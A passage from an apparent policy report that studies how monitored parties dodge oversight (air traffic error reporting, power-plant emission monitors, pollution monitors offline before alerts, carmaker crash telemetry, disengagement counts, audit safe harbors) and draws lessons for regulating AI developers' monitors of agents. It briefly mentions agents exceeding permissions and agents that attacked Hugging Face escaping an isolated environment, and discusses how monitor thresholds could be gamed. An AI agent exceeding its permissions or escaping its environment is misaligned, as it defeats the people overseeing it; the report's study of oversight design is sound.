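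The new program, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), began in July 2008. A committee of representatives from air traffic management, the FAA's safety oversight office and the controllers' union reviews each report and recommends corrective action, such as training. In 2009 the FAA also stopped putting controllers' names on the separate error reports that facilities had to file.

Reported operational errors then rose by 53 percent, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2012). One official told the IBM Center for The Business of Government that reports had "skyrocketed" because the agency had "decriminalized" them.

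The auditors were less convinced. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) notes that errors had also risen at the en-route centers, where software had been detecting them for years. It also reports that 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California that the FAA had allowed under a waiver, until it withdrew the waiver for safety reasons and reclassified them. The report's figures make it possible to separate these effects.

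| Facilities | Errors in fiscal 2009 | Errors in fiscal 2010 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| En-route centers | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | 59% |
| All other facilities, without the reclassified landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |

Excluding the reclassified landings, reports rose almost as fast at the centers, where detection was already automatic, as at facilities that had relied mainly on people. If controllers' new willingness to report had been the main cause, the increase should have been much larger at the facilities that relied on people. The comparison is imperfect because the new policies also applied to the centers and could have made staff there more willing to classify an alert as an error. Better replay tools and stricter rules on radio phrasing also affected the totals. Still, the 53 percent increase is weak evidence that removing penalties revealed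 hidden errors.

Reports to the program are better evidence. ATSAP had collected more than 70,000 by the time of the IBM Center's study. About half of those on particular events described events that were missing from the FAA's main error database, so facility managers didn't know about them. Not all of these events were losses of separation, and controllers might have reported some of them anyway. But the program clearly gave the FAA information that its ordinary reports lacked.

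The FAA obtained this information by accepting limits on how it could use it. Controllers feared that managers would use the reports against individuals, so the agency agreed not to merge them with its other safety data. Losses of separation that appeared only in ATSAP reports were therefore missing from the official count. Removing names from the other reports also made it harder for supervisors to find and help controllers who made repeated mistakes.

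The program also protected some people it probably should not have. AIN's *ATC safety program comes under scrutiny* (2012) describes an inspector general's finding that review committees had accepted reports from controllers caught sleeping or watching a personal video player on duty. The FAA learned little from these reports, since the controllers had already been caught.

### More alerts than reviewers

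By 2012 the FAA had installed automatic detection at its approach facilities. It also moved investigations of lost separation from the facilities to three regional offices, partly because of what had happened at Dallas-Fort Worth. This stopped managers from labeling their own facility's errors, but some complained that the regional staff didn't know local procedures.

The regional offices also had too few investigators. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, at least 300 employees had previously investigated errors, many of them part-time, but the three offices had only 16 investigators in total. The FAA expected 600 to 900 additional reports a day once the offices reviewed the automatic data from every facility, or roughly 40 to 55 for each investigator. The agency planned to hire more investigators, and in the meantime it investigated only alerts in which the aircraft had kept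 less than 70 percent of the required distance apart.

This resembles U.S. Bank's decision to limit its alerts according to how many investigators it had. But the FAA's software still recorded the milder cases, so auditors could see what the agency was leaving out. A regulator that received AI developers' raw alerts would similarly have to set a second threshold of its own unless it hired enough staff to review them all. The developers might then learn which alerts nobody read.

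The FAA also changed how it measured its own performance. Its old measure, the number of serious errors relative to traffic, made the agency look worse whenever it detected more of them. In 2011 it switched to the number of high-risk events per 1,000 losses of separation, with a target of no more than 20. The rate for fiscal 2011 was 24.5. After automatic detection began in January 2012, the number of confirmed losses roughly doubled within months, and the FAA met its target in most months of fiscal 2012. Officials told the IBM Center for The Business of Government that the agency met the target because of the increase in electronic reports.

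Part of the improvement may therefore have come from counting more minor errors. Suppose the FAA knows of 1,000 losses of separation, 25 of which are high-risk. If new software finds another 1,000 minor losses, the rate falls from 25 to 12.5 per 1,000 although flying is no safer. The new measure at least removes the penalty for finding minor errors. But if a regulator favored AI developers with a lower share of serious alerts, a developer could improve its ranking by lowering its thresholds and sending more false alarms. Favoring developers with fewer alerts would instead reward them for raising their thresholds.

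## Pollution monitors: penalties for missing data and evidence of switched-off sensors

Regulators took years to notice gaps in monitoring at American banks and in air traffic control. Under the rule for American power plants, a gap costs the plant money right away. If its instruments stop working, it must report and pay for an assumed level of pollution, which is often higher than the real one. State and local agencies measure outdoor air under a different rule that mostly ignores gaps, and some agencies seem to have exploited it.

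### Measuring what leaves the smokestack

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits sulfur dioxide from power plants through the Acid Rain Program. A plant needs one allowance for each ton it emits, and plants can buy and sell allowances. The EPA therefore has to know how many tons each smokestack emits.

To measure this, a plant typically runs a continuous emissions monitoring system. Analyzers measure the concentrations of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides in the exhaust gas, a meter measures its flow rate, and a computer calculates hourly emissions from these readings. Operators check the analyzers daily against gas of known concentration and periodically compare the whole system's readings with those from a separate test method. They send the hourly data to the EPA electronically every quarter.

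This comes close to external routing, because the plant can't choose which hours to report. But the readings measure a quantity of gas and are not alerts, so the plant has no threshold to set and no false alarms to review. The plant owns the monitor and pays for every ton the monitor records, so it has a motive to let the monitor fail when emissions are high.

### The missing-data rule

Part 75 of the EPA's regulations removes most of that motive. According to eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, a plant must provide substitute data whenever it burns fuel without getting a valid reading. It can avoid this by using a certified backup monitor (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

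The assumed figure depends on how long the gap lasts and how reliable the monitor has been. Reliability is the share of the plant's operating hours with valid data, normally over the last 8,760 hours, or a year of nonstop running. Under the sulfur dioxide formulas in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the plant reports the average of the hour before and the hour after the gap if it lasts up to 24 hours at a plant with at least 95 percent valid data, or up to 8 hours at a plant with 90 to 95 percent. The figure is higher for longer gaps and less reliable monitors.

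Suppose a plant normally emits sulfur dioxide at 200 parts per million (ppm), which amounts to one ton an hour. Of its last 720 valid hourly readings, 10% were above 250 ppm, 5% were above 300 ppm, and the highest was 400 ppm. Its fuel could produce at most 1,000 ppm. Allowances cost $500 each. The monitor then fails for 48 hours, during which the plant actually emits 48 tons.

| Valid data over the past year | Concentration the plant must assume | Tons charged | Extra cost |
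|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 250 ppm (90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours) | 60 | $6,000 |
| 90% to 95% | 300 ppm (95th percentile) | 72 | $12,000 |
| 80% to 90% | 400 ppm (highest reading) | 96 | $24,000 |
| Below 80% | 1,000 ppm (maximum potential) | 240 | $96,000 |

A reliable plant that repaired the monitor within a day would pay nothing extra. A plant in the bottom row loses $48,000 for each day the monitor is down, so it would gain by paying a technician almost that much to fix it a day sooner. According to eCFR, a plant with no earlier readings must assume the maximum, so never collecting valid data is also expensive.

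In the threshold model, a penalty for missed cases kept a developer monitoring only if it also applied to developers with no monitor. The missing-data rule meets that condition, and the EPA doesn't have to prove that the plant emitted anything unusual during the gap.

The rule is weaker against short gaps. Suppose a plant with no pollution controls burns a batch of high-sulfur coal for ten hours and emits at 400 ppm. If the monitor is off for those hours, the plant reports 200 ppm, the average of the hours on either side. It under-reports its emissions by ten tons, which saves it $5,000. Deliberately switching off a working monitor would be illegal, but one such gap would look much like an ordinary fault. The reliability record limits how often a plant can do this. A plant that runs all year can miss 438 hours before its record falls below 95 percent, enough for 43 ten-hour gaps if the monitor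 never fails for any other reason.

The strength of the rule also depends on the price of allowances. At $1 a ton, the worst gap in the table would cost the plant $192, which is unlikely to be enough to get a monitor repaired at night.

Plants have complied almost perfectly with the Acid Rain Program, and some researchers give the missing-data rule much of the credit. But every plant in the program faces the same rule, so researchers have no comparison group to separate its effect from those of the accuracy tests and the allowance market.

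### Cleaner air on the days that counted

The EPA also sets standards for outdoor air, and state and local agencies run the monitors that determine whether each county meets them. If a county fails, the state must impose stricter controls on its factories, and if the failure lasts, the area can lose federal highway money. The agency running the monitors doesn't pay for each high reading, as a power plant does, but it belongs to a government that would rather not burden local employers. It therefore has a motive to avoid high readings, though a weaker and less direct one than a power plant has.

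Measuring fine particles often requires technicians to collect filters and analyze them in a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily sampling and $21,000 with sampling every sixth day. It let many sites use the cheaper schedule and published the sampling dates a year in advance, so anyone could know when the monitors would be off.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air at 1,193 sites on sampling days with the air on the other five days of each six-day cycle. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on sampling days, which is about the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's average in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean.

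Several checks make coincidence unlikely. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day. He also found none around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same six-day calendar but measured pollutants that had no standards to meet. After 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap in those areas disappeared because pollution rose on the former sampling days.

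Local governments probably contributed to the gap. When the air is bad, they issue public warnings and ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10 percent more likely to issue a warning on a sampling day. But that increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, and the satellite data can't show which factories or drivers polluted less.

This could happen without anyone tampering with a monitor, because accurate readings could still give too favorable a picture of the year. Where monitors sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so more frequent sampling may solve most of the problem. An AI developer that can't afford to score every session can spend less by having software pick sessions at random. The EPA chose a fixed calendar partly because random visits would have been harder to administer.

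### Monitors that went offline before bad air

In September 2013, officials seeking political revenge closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, onto the George Washington Bridge, and called it a traffic study. A state-run particle monitor in nearby Jersey City was offline for 13 days, including the five days of traffic jams. It was the monitor's longest outage in ten years. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

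Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors like this one tended to stop when their operators expected dirty air. The agencies that run monitors often also forecast pollution and issue public alerts when they expect unhealthy air. These alerts are based on forecasts, unlike the automatic signals from AI monitors. The researchers examined 21 alerts in Jersey City between 2007 and 2014. The firehouse monitor normally produced data on 88 percent of days. That share fell by 10 percentage points in the week around an alert and by about 29 points at the alert itself. When the researchers assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, only 1.4 percent of trials produced a change as large as the weekly one.

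They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 159 showed a statistically significant change around alerts, compared with about 68 expected by chance. The excess came from monitors that worked less around alerts. The suspicious monitors clustered in certain places. They included 23 of the 86 monitors in the Phoenix area, but very few in Chicago and Philadelphia. Most monitors worked as usual around alerts. Mu and colleagues published the study, now peer-reviewed, in The Review of Economics and Statistics in May 2026.

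Under the EPA's rules, skipping high-pollution days could bring a monitor's average below the legal limit. A monitor could usually miss a quarter of its scheduled readings, and the EPA calculated averages from the rest. Suppose a monitor would record 12 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter on 80 days and 40 micrograms on the other ten. The true average is 15.1, just above the annual standard of 15 that applied at the time. If the agency running the monitor skips the ten dirty days, the average falls to 12, and the monitor still has data for 89 percent of days. Switching it off for most of the 90 days would be less useful, because the EPA could find a violation from as few as 11 readings.

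EPA officials told Mu and colleagues that agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an approaching pollution episode. That would explain why the outages tended to begin a few days before an alert. It explains less well why monitors in counties that were already violating a standard were 64 percent more likely to show the pattern than others in the same state. Agencies in those counties may have prepared more carefully, so the study can't prove that they meant to hide pollution. But whatever the reason, the missing days make the air look cleaner than it was.

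The same officials seemed less concerned about strategic behavior by state and local governments than by companies. If agencies with only an indirect stake in the readings avoid bad ones, a company that pays for bad readings has more reason to avoid them. But a company may also face closer inspection, so the share of suspicious monitors in this study is a poor estimate of how many AI developers would switch off their monitors.

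In a simple model by Mu and colleagues, the operator of a pollution monitor chooses which days to report. It will report every day only if the penalty for missing one day is at least the cost of producing a reading plus the fine for one more violation. If a reading costs $100 and one more violation would add $10,000 in fines, the penalty must be at least $10,100. The rules for outdoor air imposed no penalty for missing a few days.

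They suggest filling gaps with estimates, as the Acid Rain Program does, but using realistic figures rather than pessimistic ones. For fine particles, a weighted average of readings from other monitors within 20 miles explained 81 percent of the variation in actual readings. This method could fill only 39 percent of the gaps, because many monitors had no working monitor nearby, but models based partly on satellite data could fill the rest. In the example above, an estimate of 40 for each skipped day would return the average to 15.1, so the agency would gain nothing by skipping those days.

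### Smokestack monitors in China

Many Chinese companies control the smokestack monitors that record their emissions and have a direct stake in the readings. They install and maintain the monitors themselves or hire a contractor, and connect them to the environment ministry's platform, according to Dialogue Earth's *People power monitoring pollution in China*. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics center at the University of Chicago, says the central government monitors more than 30,000 plants this way and local governments monitor more than 200,000 others. It adds that firms can manipulate the readings. Power companies might want to do so because high emissions could bring heavy fines or forced closure, while plants that upgraded their equipment could earn extra payments, according to Eco-Business' *False emissions reporting undermines China's pollution fight*.

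*Monitoring by Monitoring* (2026) studied what happened when China added a quality-control system with third-party audits to these monitors. Manipulation fell and firms reported higher concentrations, which suggests that they had been underreporting. Concentrations later declined and the surrounding air improved. If a regulator began auditing AI monitors, a rise in alerts could likewise mean that developers were monitoring more honestly.

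Giving control of the monitor to an outsider doesn't always remove the conflict of interest. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a working paper from February 2026, examines Chinese cities whose outdoor air monitors were run by outside firms. The cities didn't choose these firms, and the assignments were unrelated to the cities' economies or environments. Cities then began buying more from the firms assigned to them, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time they signed the contracts. Cities whose officials were 58 or older, with little prospect of promotion, did not make these extra purchases. An outside evaluator of AI monitors could face the same conflict of interest if it also sold other services to the developer.

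### Benzene at the refinery fence

In a 2015 rule for oil refineries, the EPA took a gentler approach to benzene, which causes cancer. Refineries place sampling tubes around the edge of their property and send them to a laboratory every two weeks. The EPA publishes the results. If the annual average of benzene from the refinery exceeds an "action level" of 9 micrograms per cubic meter, the refinery must find the cause and fix it. Exceeding the level is not itself a violation, but failing to investigate or make repairs can be.

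The refinery controls the samplers, just as a power plant controls its monitors, but a high reading leads to repairs and bad publicity instead of a charge for every ton emitted. In the threshold model, this lowers K without the broad immunity that some states gave to environmental audits. K stays above zero because the results are published, so neighbors and their lawyers can read them too.

A similar rule for AI could require a developer to investigate when its agents' confirmed attempts to exceed their permissions passed a set rate, such as 50 per million sessions over three months. A single alert would then have little consequence for the developer. But averaging works better for benzene, which harms people through long exposure, than for AI agents, because one successful attack can do enormous damage even in a quarter when the average is low. The developer could also stay below the rate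 by raising its alert threshold, while a refinery can't make its sampling tubes absorb less benzene.

### What a missing-data rule for AI would need

A missing-data rule could stop developers from switching monitors off to avoid the costs of routing. In the earlier example, routing cut the value of the monitor to $1.7 million a quarter, so a developer that spent $3 million a quarter to run it would lose $1.3 million and shut it down. If the rule charged more than $1.3 million a quarter for leaving every session unmonitored, the developer would keep the monitor. It would still set the threshold at 2.88, because the charge would be the same at any threshold.

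To calculate such a charge, a regulator would need to know how much the developer's AI systems had done. The EPA's rule applies whenever a plant burns fuel, which is hard to hide because the plant sells the electricity. An AI developer could report its sessions, agent actions or computing time, and auditors could compare the totals with customer bills and data center records. The totals would have to distinguish between kinds of activity, because ten minutes of work by an agent with an administrator's password can be more dangerous than a million conversations about recipes.

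The regulator would also need an uptime record showing which sessions each monitor had scored. But a developer could easily meet that requirement alone with a monitor that hardly ever fires, like TD Bank's for Zelle payments. Outdoor air rules require the operator of a gas monitor to expose it to gas of known concentration every two weeks. If the reading is too far off, the operator must discard all the data since the last successful check. A regulator could similarly test an AI monitor with planted examples at random times and, if it missed too many, treat every session since its last successful test as unmonitored. The developer would then have to keep the monitor's alert threshold low enough to pass.

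The hardest part is deciding what to assume about unmonitored sessions. The sulfur in a plant's fuel limits how much sulfur dioxide it can emit, but no such limit exists for the harm an agent might do. Basing the assumption on a developer's own past alerts, as the EPA does with a plant's past readings, would penalize careful companies. Suppose one developer's sensitive monitor raises 100 alerts per million sessions, while a competitor's monitor, set to a higher threshold, raises 10. If each developer leaves a million sessions unmonitored, the first would pay for 100 assumed alerts and the second for 10. Power plants don't have this problem because 200 ppm means the same thing at every plant. A flat charge for each unmonitored session of a given type would treat the two developers equally.

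The penalty for missing data could be lower if other safeguards were working. Under the power plant rule in the eCFR, a plant whose monitor has been unreliable may report a lower figure if it can show that its pollution controls worked properly during the gap. A developer might get a similar reduction for agents without internet access, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an environment without it.

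An AI developer that keeps its logs can score them later, whereas a power plant can't measure smoke that has already drifted away. A law could give developers 30 days to score the sessions their monitors failed to score, and charge them only for those they never scored. Late scoring can't stop an attack in progress, so a smaller charge for the delay might still be necessary. The rule would also give developers a reason to keep users' private conversations longer, since they would have to pay for any they deleted before scoring.

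## Automated vehicles: crash reports that depend on onboard telemetry

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. How many of these crashes a company learns about depends largely on its telemetry, the data its vehicles send back over a wireless connection. A carmaker that never learns of such a crash doesn't have to report it and pays nothing, whereas a power plant whose monitor fails has to assume a high level of pollution and pay for it.

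### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving, at least in some conditions.

Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of these results:

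- somebody died or went to a hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle had to be towed away (automated driving systems only).

Companies with automated driving systems also send monthly reports of many minor crashes, including any likely to have caused more than $1,000 in property damage.

The duty to report begins when the company has "notice" of the crash, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Notice can come from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. But the order, like the American law on child abuse images, doesn't require companies to look for what they must report. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, says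 they must report "only those crashes that they know about".

The 2025 amendment, in force since June 16 of that year, made reporting easier.

| | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crash with a death, a hospital trip or a vulnerable road user hit | Report within 1 day of notice | 5 days |
| Level 2 crash with only an airbag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Level 2 crash with only a tow-away | 5 days | No report |
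| Monthly reports | Due even if there was nothing new | Due only after a reportable crash |

The amendment left the definition of notice much the same, so it made reporting easier without requiring anyone to look harder. In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that requiring reports of near-misses, as some commenters wanted, would have increased the burden on companies. The order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation.

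### Why better telemetry produces more reports

Suppose one carmaker's vehicles have 500 reportable crashes in a year and signal the company whenever an airbag deploys. The company learns of 475 and reports them. A competitor's vehicles drive just as much and have 1,000 such crashes, but the company relies on customers to report them, so it learns of 100. The first company's record looks nearly five times worse, though its vehicles crash half as often.

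NHTSA warns that a maker of Level 2 cars with good telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and a maker with little telemetry may never hear of a crash, or may hear of it without learning that the driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA also doesn't collect the number of vehicles each company has on the road or the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

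*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, tallied the Level 2 reports that carmakers filed between July 2021 and December 2025, and the counts are extremely uneven.

| Carmaker | Level 2 reports |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 |
| Second-highest maker | 99 |
| Third-highest maker | 60 |
| Eight other makers | 10 to 31 each |
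| Nine other makers | Fewer than 10 each |

Tesla filed about 85 percent of the reports, and 83 percent of Tesla's reports came from telemetry. Level 2 technology is common in other companies' cars too. A study of nine other large carmakers found that 54 percent of their 2023 models could keep themselves centered in a lane. The NTSB concluded that crashes involving Level 2 systems are probably underreported.

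Telemetry doesn't explain the whole gap. If we remove every report that came from telemetry, Tesla still accounts for about 415 of the remaining reports, a little over half. This probably understates Tesla's share, because without telemetry the company would still have learned of some of the removed crashes from customers or lawyers. Tesla's cars may also use Level 2 systems for more miles, or crash more often while using them. We can't separate these explanations using the reports.

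### Two crashes Ford didn't know about

In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Ford learned of the first crash almost two weeks later from an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the second about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford then reported both to NHTSA, as the order required. The deadline ran from when Ford learned of each crash, so these delays didn't make the reports late.

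Both cars could transmit data to Ford, but the company's telemetry programs did not include airbag deployment, the most obvious automatic sign of a serious crash. The car in Philadelphia called 911 by itself and sent Ford some crash data, but nothing to show whether BlueCruise was on. The NTSB found that the relevant telemetry program was "never intended" to meet the reporting order's requirements.

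Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports in four and a half years. NHTSA's records list telemetry as the source for two of them, though in one of those cases the driver had told the company. Most of the possible incidents Ford reviews come through its insurance service program, and it considers only about 8 to 14 percent of them relevant enough to investigate further. Adding an airbag signal would give Ford more incidents to triage and more crashes to report.

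NHTSA says it checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to make sure companies report what they should. But in both of these crashes, the police and the NTSB needed Ford's help to find out whether BlueCruise had been on. A police report may therefore record a collision without giving NHTSA any reason to think the order applied.

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests cars, objects that the notice rule lets companies avoid reporting by saying they don't collect telemetry, even while using vehicle data to develop their products. It wants any company technically able to receive data from its vehicles to be required to identify crashes. The NTSB would require new Level 2 cars to have telemetry that alerts the manufacturer to reportable crashes.

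Consumer Reports' rule would cover many cars already on the road, but it would give makers some reason to sell cars that can't transmit data. That reason is probably weak, since customers want connected maps and apps. The NTSB's rule would remove the option of selling new cars that can't transmit data, but older cars will be on the road for many years.

NHTSA kept its definition of notice, noting that it covers information from any source, not just telemetry. This doesn't resolve the objection, because a broad definition can't help when no information reaches the company.

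### Why carmakers keep their telemetry

There is no public evidence here that companies have reduced their telemetry to avoid reports. Neither the NTSB's analysis of the order nor Consumer Reports' criticism of it names a company that did so. Ford's gap shows that a company can leave out a useful signal, but the NTSB doesn't attribute that choice to the order. However, a decision to drop a planned airbag signal would leave little trace.

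Tesla had the strongest motive to collect less telemetry. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2024), an unofficial copy of a news article, Reuters found that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported through October 2024. Reuters cited unnamed sources who said the company "despises" the reporting order and had concluded that only a change of administration would get rid of it. If the sources were right, Tesla preferred fighting the order to losing the data. Telemetry was still the source of most of Tesla's reports through 2025.

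NHTSA estimates that a report takes only two hours to file, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. At that rate, Tesla's 2,439 reports would have taken about 1,100 hours a year, or roughly half of one full-time job. The larger burdens come after filing. NHTSA publishes the reports every month under the company's name, and says that Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations, which can lead to recalls. In the threshold model, this means that k is tiny but K can be very large.

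But the benefits of telemetry, which belong in B, are also large. Carmakers use it to learn how their systems perform on real roads and to improve them. Federal law requires carmakers to report safety defects whether or not the order applies, and one that finds a fault early can fix it before selling another 100,000 cars with it.

Vehicle data can also help a company defend itself in court. In the San Antonio crash, Ford's data showed that the car had warned its driver twice in the last 30 seconds before impact to watch the road, and that he looked ahead for only about one of the last five seconds. Opposing lawyers could use the data too, because the NTSB found that Ford's system let a driver reset its distraction timer with a brief glance at the road.

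These benefits don't depend on every signal. Ford could study how BlueCruise performed without learning when an airbag had deployed. So a company that values telemetry might still leave out the few signals that create a duty to report. Similarly, an AI developer could keep detailed logs of how well its agents complete their tasks but not run a monitor that checks whether they exceed their permissions.

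The incentive to avoid monitoring is weaker for robotaxis, because the company operates the cars and will soon notice if one stops responding. NHTSA expects makers and operators of automated driving systems to monitor all crashes routinely. AI agents that a developer runs internally resemble robotaxis in this respect, while models that customers run on their own computers are more like privately owned cars.

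### California's disengagement reports

California tried to learn about problems before they became crashes. Rules that took effect in 2014 required companies testing self-driving cars with a human at the wheel to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly count of "disengagements". The DMV published the counts, and journalists soon began ranking companies by miles driven per disengagement.

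A switch back to manual driving counted as a disengagement only if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. When the DMV adopted this definition, it explained that it didn't want reports of routine handovers. Each company therefore had to decide which takeovers had been necessary for safety.

Google's first report, covering September 2014 to November 2015, shows how much that decision affected the count. Google reported 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, 69 of them because a driver had taken over for safety, but said its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. Engineers replayed takeovers in a simulator and found that without them the car would have hit something in 13 cases.

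Apple changed its count more visibly. Until mid-2018 it reported about one disengagement per mile. It told the DMV that its drivers took over whenever a car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, as a cautious company would want. From July it counted only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. It reported 28 over the next five months, or about one every 2,000 miles. The cars can't have improved that much so quickly, so most of the change must have come from the new definition. Apple disclosed the new definition, unlike the managers at Dallas-Fort Worth who relabeled air traffic controllers' errors.

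A company could also stay out of the count altogether. In several years, Tesla reported no automated test miles in California because it classed the systems its customers were using as driver assistance.

Critics' more serious worry was that publishing the count would discourage test drivers from taking over. A driver who brakes because a cyclist looks unsteady may add one to the company's total, but waiting adds nothing if the cyclist rides on safely. In the threshold model, the takeover is an alert, and the company can raise the threshold by telling its drivers to be less cautious.

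The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The changes in definition show that companies cared about the count, but not that any driver waited too long to take over because of it. Companies also had their own reasons to reduce takeovers. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber was struggling to meet an internal target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, a state that didn't require disengagement reports. Executives who want to show progress can put pressure on test drivers even where regulators don't require companies to report the count.

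Kyle Vogt, a founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in 2020 that disengagements do not show whether a self-driving car is ready for commercial use, since drivers also take over out of caution or courtesy. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, made similar objections. The companies had an interest in saying so, but a few disengagements could in fact change the rankings. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement to Waymo's 13,000. Baidu had driven only 108,000 miles and reported six disengagements, and two more would have brought it down to about Waymo's level. Routes also affected the results, because drivers have fewer reasons to intervene on an empty suburban road than in downtown San Francisco.

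The DMV said the reports were not meant for comparing companies, but it kept publishing the figures that made comparison possible. Rules it proposed in April 2025 would replace the disengagement count with reports of system failures that affect the driving task. They also call for data on hard braking and vehicles immobilized in traffic.

Hard braking is easier to define consistently, because sensors can measure how quickly a car slows down and the state can set the threshold. A test driver who takes over as a precaution no longer adds to a published total. But a company might now tune its software to brake more gently, even when a sudden stop would be safer. Immobilized cars are harder to hide, since other drivers get stuck behind them. Reports of system failures still depend on the company's judgment about what counts as a failure.

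## Safe harbors and limits on how regulators may use alerts

Carmakers kept their telemetry despite NHTSA's reporting order, largely because they needed the data to improve their vehicles. When a monitor is less useful to a company, lawmakers can try to keep it running by reducing the penalties that follow from an alert or limiting what regulators and courts may do with the alert.

In the 1990s, many American states gave companies several kinds of legal protection for environmental audits. Some companies had checked their own plants, discovered that practices they thought harmless were breaking pollution limits, and told regulators. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), regulators who might never have found the violations fined these companies heavily instead of rewarding them. The best-known case involved Coors in Colorado. The fines led companies to ask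 for legal protection.

### What each protection removes

An alert can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a damaging news story, and a protection against one may not cover the others.

| Protection | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced penalties | Some or all of the fine for a violation the alert reveals | Lawsuits, publicity |
| Immunity from private suits | The claims for damages that the law names | Government penalties, publicity |
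| Exclusion from evidence | Use of the alert in court | Other proof of the same event, such as the company's logs |
| Confidentiality | Requests by journalists or rivals under public-records laws | Fines, subpoenas, leaks |
| Ban on enforcement use | Government cases built on the alert | Government cases built on other evidence, private suits |
| Independent recipient | The enforcement agency's direct view of the alert | Subpoenas to the recipient, requests by the agency for the same facts |

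Immunity from private suits could protect a company from people it reports or from people harmed when it doesn't report. American banks are immune from suits by customers whose transactions they report. A similar rule would protect OpenAI from suits by users it wrongly reported to the police, but not from suits by the families in Tumbler Ridge, who are suing because the company stayed silent. Blocking those suits would require immunity for the harm itself, which is much harder to justify.

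Even with these protections, a company's staff would still spend time answering questions about false alarms. In the worked example, that time raised the threshold more than true alerts did. A law meant to keep monitors sensitive would therefore also have to limit follow-up questions. It could, for instance, let the regulator ask only about alerts that reviewers had confirmed and a small sample of the rest.

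Most protections also have exclusions. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy, a company pays no penalty beyond what it gained by breaking the rule if it finds the violation through a voluntary audit, reports it promptly, and corrects it. The agency also generally won't recommend prosecuting the company. But the policy excludes crimes by individuals, repeat violations, and violations that caused serious harm or an imminent danger (Stoner and Miller, 1999, *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*). Other programs exclude recklessness or deliberate acts.

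These exclusions are reasonable for an annual audit, but they could remove most of the protection for a monitor that runs constantly. The EPA's policy doesn't cover a violation if a similar one occurred at the same plant in the past several years. In the worked example, a developer that routes its alerts catches 55 bad sessions in one quarter. If those sessions count as similar violations, 54 of them are repeats.

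Excluding serious harm from a safe harbor has a comparable effect. Suppose 19 in 20 true alerts cost the developer about $10,500 each when it routes them to the regulator, while the twentieth reveals serious harm and costs $1 million. The average is about $60,000, as in the worked example. A safe harbor that excludes serious harm lowers the average only to $50,000. The developer can't tell in advance which kind of alert it will get, so it will give the protection little weight when it decides how sensitive to make the monitor.

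Sending alerts automatically creates another problem for a safe harbor modeled on self-disclosure. The EPA rewards a company for choosing to come forward, but a developer whose software sends every alert to a regulator doesn't make that choice. If reporting earned immunity, the developer would be immune for everything its monitor detected, including problems it never tried to fix. Lawmakers could avoid this by restricting how regulators use the alert, while leaving the developer liable for the underlying event if someone proves it with other evidence.

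### Whether protected companies audited more

The state environmental laws offer the most direct test of whether protection makes companies look harder for violations. By the late 1990s, more than 20 states had laws that kept audit findings out of court (privilege), excused companies that reported them (immunity), or both. Another 11 states had adopted milder policies. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which advises state lawmakers, interviewed environmental managers at 988 manufacturing plants about their audits, and Stoner and Miller report the results.

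| Plant's state | Audited four years earlier | Audited at the time of the survey | Auditing plants that had ever disclosed a violation they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege or immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| Audit policy | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

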